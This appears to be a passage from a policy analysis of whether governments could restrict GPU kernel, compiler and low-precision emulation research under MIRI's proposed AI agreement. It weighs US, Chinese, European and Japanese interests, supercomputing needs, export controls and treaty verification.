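Double-precision speed is the clearest hardware example. In 2013 NVIDIA sold two gaming cards with the same chip design, the GTX Titan and the GTX 780. The Titan did double-precision arithmetic at a third of its single-precision speed, and the 780 at a twenty-fourth. Recent gaming chips have so few double-precision circuits that the ratio is one to 64. Games hardly need double precision, and the slow speed gives laboratories a reason to buy more expensive cards. The limit has lasted because a driver can't add circuits, although emulation now avoids it for large matrix products.

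Licence terms are easier to write, but users can also ignore them more easily. Since late 2017, the licence for NVIDIA's gaming drivers has barred their use in data centres, except for blockchain work. Large companies have good reason to comply, because NVIDIA could sue them or stop supplying them, but several smaller cloud services rent out gaming cards by the hour.

NVIDIA has also tried to slow one kind of program. In 2021 it added a limiter to new gaming cards, roughly halving their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. Miners had regained full speed by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and NVIDIA then removed the limiter.

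Slowing down AI kernels would be harder than slowing down Ethereum mining. Mining was a single, fixed calculation that no game or simulation needed, whereas a driver that slowed 8-bit matrix products would also slow upscaling in games and chemistry software that uses those products to emulate higher-precision arithmetic. Like miners, anyone trying to train a forbidden model would have a strong financial motive to defeat the limiter.

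The opposite approach would be for chips to run only approved kernels. NVIDIA's GPUs already won't load firmware without the company's signature, so a similar check on kernels might be technically possible. But games compile shaders on the player's own machine, and Triton compiles a new kernel whenever a scientist changes the code. Each of these would need a signature before it could run. People without permission to program the chip would mostly be limited to software that had already been approved.

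NVIDIA opposes building government controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that NVIDIA's GPUs do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. That December NVIDIA announced monitoring software that can report where a customer's chips are, but customers choose whether to install it. NVIDIA profits from selling chips without restrictions, so it has a financial interest in this security argument. Still, a secret way to disable thousands of hospital or laboratory computers would be dangerous if it leaked.

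A government could more simply order NVIDIA to stop improving certain routines. The company employs many of the best kernel engineers and controls the closed parts of CUDA, and its releases are public. Officials could test each new version of cuBLAS against the last. This would be much easier to enforce than any rule for individuals. However, chemists would lose the same improvements as AI companies, and outsiders could still publish faster kernels.

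### Why partial enforcement might be enough

A restriction could slow research a great deal even if it didn't catch everyone. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work relevant to frontier AI. Far fewer can lead such work. In an interview quoted in the notes to Article IX, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

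Most of these people work for companies with lawyers, investors and a lot to lose. If the research became a crime, many would stop even if no one inspected them, and investors would put their money elsewhere. Scher informally expects the total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

If the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that MIRI cites shrank in proportion to effort, it would fall to a factor of about 1.12 even at 10% of the effort, the upper end of that range. A hundredfold improvement would take around 42 years instead of four. The assumption is crude, since the remaining researchers might concentrate on the best ideas, and AI agents could replace much of the missing labour.

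The argument is strongest for work that only AI companies pay for, such as communication software for huge training runs. It is weaker for kernels and compilers, because people outside AI, such as chemistry departments, oil companies and games studios, would still fund faster matrix routines for lawful reasons, and an AI project could use whatever they published. To prevent that, officials would have to restrict this non-AI work too, or at least its publication. They would then have to regulate many people whom Scher's estimate leaves out, most of whom have never worked on AI.

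## Whether governments would accept a restriction

Rules for kernel and compiler research would also affect weapons laboratories, weather services and national supercomputing centres, and governments pay for nearly all of these. MIRI's agreement would need the consent of at least two such governments, the United States and China.

### The United States

American weapons designers rely on simulation partly because their government agreed to give up nuclear tests. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons underground in 1992. When President Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a complete ban on tests, he promised the weapons laboratories a programme of experiments and simulation to check that ageing warheads would still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads, still buys some of the world's largest supercomputers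 for this, including El Capitan.

A narrow restriction would not affect most of the weapons software. That software simulates shock waves, flowing metal and radiation, mostly by updating grids rather than multiplying large matrices, and MIRI's November agreement allows research on specific applications. A rule against better general compilers would be a bigger problem, because AMD's compiler for El Capitan is built on LLVM, as is Triton.

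Governments would probably find inspection harder to accept. Under the agreement, inspectors would monitor every supercomputer, and it's difficult to imagine Congress letting Chinese officials examine a machine that simulates warheads, or Beijing letting American officials examine one of its own. Exempting weapons machines would leave a large gap. El Capitan, one such machine, has more than 43,000 AMD processors, each with a peak of about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half its peak speed, it could perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for a banned training run, in about 13 hours.

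The Energy Department has also committed to AI in its civilian research. President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI across the 17 national laboratories. Its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) covers the funding, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a total of 297 projects in the first year.

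The department probably uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI tools for researchers, not the kind of system MIRI fears. Still, a president who signed MIRI's agreement would be promising to prevent something that a large federal programme says it is funding.

Article VIII could restrict some of the mission's work. Argonne National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026) lists 21 challenge areas, including using AI to help translate old Fortran and C++ simulation codes into portable software. The mission also has a team that provides hardware and software for large-scale AI training. An advisory subcommittee of the DOE Office of Science (2026) lists innovation in algorithms, computing architectures and software among the mission's needs. The NNSA also has a stake in the mission, since it supplied nine of the 33 topics on an early shortlist.

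Some American scientists would not mind if the Genesis Mission ended. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputed accounts that his office had diverted research funds to the mission. Scientists who think they are losing grants to AI might support a limit on AI research if it did not affect their own software.

### Whether Genesis depends on emulation

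Matsuoka writes that Genesis has explicitly identified Ozaki emulation as its fallback for double-precision work on AI hardware. If that is right, the United States has made low-precision kernels part of its plan for science and would be reluctant to restrict them.

However, Matsuoka's source is a February 2026 article in the trade publication HPCwire, not a department document. Matsuoka's references include a 2025 department white paper by Rick Stevens and colleagues on a mixed-precision path to FP64, but Matsuoka doesn't cite it for this claim. None of the mission's 21 challenge areas is specifically about emulation.

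The department's purchases suggest that it wants both AI supercomputers and high-precision simulation systems. Gil has said that the new AI machines should complement the simulation systems. Discovery, the next flagship at Oak Ridge, will use AMD's MI430X with full native FP64, according to AMD's account in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026*. Doudna, in California, will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, which has much less FP64. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility is developing two more AI systems, Solstice and Equinox, with NVIDIA and Oracle, according to its *Genesis Mission*.

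Staff at Argonne National Laboratory are cautious about emulation. Rangel (2026) teaches in *The Mixed Precision Landscape* that emulation is useful where native FP64 is weak but doesn't help with every problem size. Argonne's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to establish when cuBLAS's version is safe to use. It cites speedups of up to 13.2 times for double-precision matrix products, along with possible hidden drawbacks. Emulation therefore looks like one of several options the laboratories are testing. A restriction on low-precision kernels would hurt users of Doudna more than users of Discovery.

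### China

American export rules limit which NVIDIA chips Chinese organisations can buy, so these organisations have a strong reason to get more performance from domestic chips. The table gives the peak rates that *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects for several Chinese chips and NVIDIA's H100, in trillions of operations per second. A dash means that the paper lists no rate.

| Chip | FP16 | FP32 | FP64 |
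|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 67 | 34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | 256 | – | – |
| MetaX Xiyun C500 | 280 | 36 | – |
| Moore Threads MTT S4000 | 100 | 25 | – |
| Cambricon MLU370-X8 | 96 | 24 | – |
| Shenwei SW26010-Pro | 55.3 | 14 | 14 |

Some of these chips are several years old. Only the Shenwei chip, which China built for supercomputers, has a listed FP64 rate, and that rate is less than half the H100's.

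The matrix units on Huawei's Ascend 910A accept 16-bit numbers but not FP32. Xue and colleagues, at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, recover most of FP32's accuracy by slicing, much as in Ozaki scheme I. They split each matrix into two FP16 matrices and compute three of the four products, leaving out the smallest. The matrix units can perform 256 trillion operations per second, and since each result takes three products, the program can perform at most 85 trillion FP32-like operations per second. It reached 65.3 trillion. The chip's vector circuits, which can work in FP32 directly, peak at about 2 trillion.

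The method keeps 22 significant bits instead of FP32's 24, and only for numbers that fit FP16's narrow range. Many chemistry programs need far more precision.

Good kernels matter even more on the 910A than on a GPU. The programmer must program every movement of data between the chip's memories, and no automatic cache makes up for a poor choice of tiles. The 910A can also do 213 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, compared with 153 for NVIDIA's A100, so a matrix kernel has to reuse each number about 1.4 times as much to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

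In July 2026 much the same team published *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of scientific computing on three generations of Ascend chips. They measured 324 trillion operations per second for FP16 matrix multiplication on one of the two dies in a 910C, or 86% of that die's peak. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector reached only 0.7 to 1.5 trillion, because memory bandwidth limits it.

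One of the study's five applications simulates a quantum computer with 30 qubits. The program stores about a billion complex numbers, which take up 8.6 gigabytes in single precision. Each quantum operation changes all of them, so a simple program reads and writes a total of 17 gigabytes per operation. The team merged neighbouring operations and applied several to each tile while it was in fast memory. This reduced the running time on a 910C from 22.2 seconds to 11.4. The older 910A took 27.5 seconds without merging, so better software shortened the running time of this program far more than two generations of hardware did.

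The A800, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, took 14.3 seconds with NVIDIA's quantum library, even though it has more memory bandwidth. In another test, the Ascend chips computed an approximate decomposition of a 10,000-row matrix about ten times as fast as cuSOLVER did on an H800.

These are successes, but the team chose programs it could adapt. The matrix decomposition ran in single precision with a fairly loose tolerance, and the program needed an extra correction step to remain stable. In the HPL-MxP benchmark, the ordinary processors beside the Ascend chips did the FP64 work. The results are good evidence that Ascend can support some scientific computing, but not that it can replace a machine with strong FP64.

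### China's compilers and libraries

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, with a compiler, drivers, mathematical routines and communication software. In September 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of that year and to open the interfaces to its compiler. Xue and colleagues tested versions 6.3 and 8.0, so their results may understate what the current software can do.

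Other Chinese projects aim to let developers write a kernel once and run it on several makes of chip. Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere developed TileLang, which resembles Triton and builds on the compiler TVM. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, it published kernels in TileLang as well as CUDA, and Huawei announced support for the model on Ascend almost immediately. Huawei also has a version of Triton for Ascend. FlagTree, a project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, brings together Triton back ends for several Chinese chips.

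These languages don't remove the need for work on each chip. Xue and colleagues wrote their kernels in Huawei's own version of C++, which gives programmers direct control over data movement. Somebody must also write and improve each back end, and a restriction on compiler research could stop that work.

China would probably lose more than the United States from a freeze on software alone, because its chips and tools are less mature and its engineers have more to gain from tuning them. Adding a freeze on chip design might make the deal more attractive to Chinese negotiators, because it would hold back NVIDIA as well as Huawei. But if the deal also stopped production of new AI chips, China would be left with a smaller stock of them than the United States.

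### Europe and Japan

Europe and Japan have less frontier AI to give up, but their public supercomputers depend heavily on American chips. Germany's JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, uses about 24,000 NVIDIA processors. Germany's Blue Lion will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, and France's planned Alice Recoque will use AMD's MI430X. An American commitment to stop improving NVIDIA's cuBLAS library would therefore affect German scientists even if Germany made no such commitment.

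Japan has a direct interest in low-precision kernels. FugakuNEXT, its next flagship supercomputer, will combine Fujitsu processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Slides from a FugakuNEXT seminar at RIKEN (2025) call the use of low-precision matrix units "vital" and raise the question of how scientific applications can thrive while high-precision speed stagnates. Matsuoka's work on FP8 is part of the same project. Exempting double-precision libraries while restricting FP8 kernels would be of limited use to Japan.

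Open compilers give both regions some protection, since engineers there can repair or extend the code themselves. Europe is also paying for processors based on RISC-V, so it has reason to resist rules against open technical work. It has unusual bargaining power because ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, is Dutch.

### China's draft export controls

The United States and China already restrict AI technology, but mainly to deny it to others. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or programming interface. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance,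 according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Whether the draft covers compilers, kernels and operator libraries (collections of kernels for AI) depends on the wording of its entries, especially those on computing clusters, which can't do much without such software. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licences for open-source exports. The exemption should protect published versions of TileLang, FlagTree and CANN. A kernel that Huawei or DeepSeek had kept private would not be exempt if an entry covered it.

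Under an export control, Huawei can improve CANN as quickly as it likes and needs permission only to send certain results abroad. A mutual restriction would require both Huawei and NVIDIA to stop some of their work at home. Governments impose export controls to keep an advantage, so China's draft and America's chip rules are weak evidence that either country would give one up. The exemptions are also evidence against governments accepting MIRI's proposal, because both countries exempt most published technology, whereas a ban on research would have to stop people from publishing it.

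### The dispute over RISC-V

Anybody can design a chip around RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, without paying for a licence. In October 2023 Reuters reported that several members of Congress, including the chairmen of two House committees, wanted to limit American cooperation with China on RISC-V. One of the chairmen, Michael McCaul, proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before working on it with Chinese organisations.

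RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, compared it with other open standards such as Ethernet and USB. Restricting discussion of the standard could have kept American engineers out of meetings that shaped later versions, while China would still have had access to the public document. The organisation had already moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members worried about American restrictions.

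In April 2024 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks and would have to avoid harming American companies in international groups. No licence requirement of the kind McCaul proposed seems to have followed.

A restriction on kernels would probably meet similar resistance. American, European and Chinese engineers all contribute to LLVM and Triton, and companies in each place depend on them. If one country restricted its own engineers, the others could carry on without them. A mutual restriction would avoid that problem, but it would also affect companies' work at home, which McCaul's proposal largely left alone. But those lawmakers wanted an advantage over China, and governments that feared a catastrophe might accept restrictions that they would reject in a trade dispute.

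### What might persuade governments

Exemptions for science would remove many of the objections. The United States could keep improving its weapons codes, and engineers everywhere could keep working on sparse solvers and Fourier transforms, without helping AI developers much. A compromise on low-precision matrix kernels would be difficult, because AI developers want them and Japan is counting on them for science.

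The nuclear test ban suggests that governments could also offer scientists something in return. If an agreement stopped large training runs, AI companies would have many idle chips, and governments could buy time on them for research. For a materials group that lost a 20% faster kernel, twice as many GPUs would far more than make up for the loss. But many of those GPUs might be B300s, which would need good emulation software for double-precision work.

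Fear of advanced AI could matter more than any of this. If American and Chinese leaders came to share MIRI's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would consider slower progress in simulation a minor loss by comparison. The two countries have taken one modest step together, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement didn't require either country to give up any research, and both have kept investing heavily in AI since then.

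Each government would also want to know what the other could gain by cheating. A secret kernel that doubled the speed of training would be of little use while inspectors were watching all the large clusters. It would become valuable if its owner left the agreement, because it would shorten a 60-day training run to 30 days and give the other side half as long to respond. Governments would therefore probably want reliable monitoring of chips before they accepted limits on research, but that monitoring would reduce the need for the limits.

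Governments would find a rule that covered only frontier developers' efficiency work easier to accept than one for all kernel research, since it would not affect weapons laboratories or weather services. It would still burden the United States more than other countries, because most of the leading developers are American. The United States would probably ask for something in exchange, and an obvious demand would be limits on Huawei's chips and CANN. China would then have to give up some of the work that makes it less dependent on NVIDIA.
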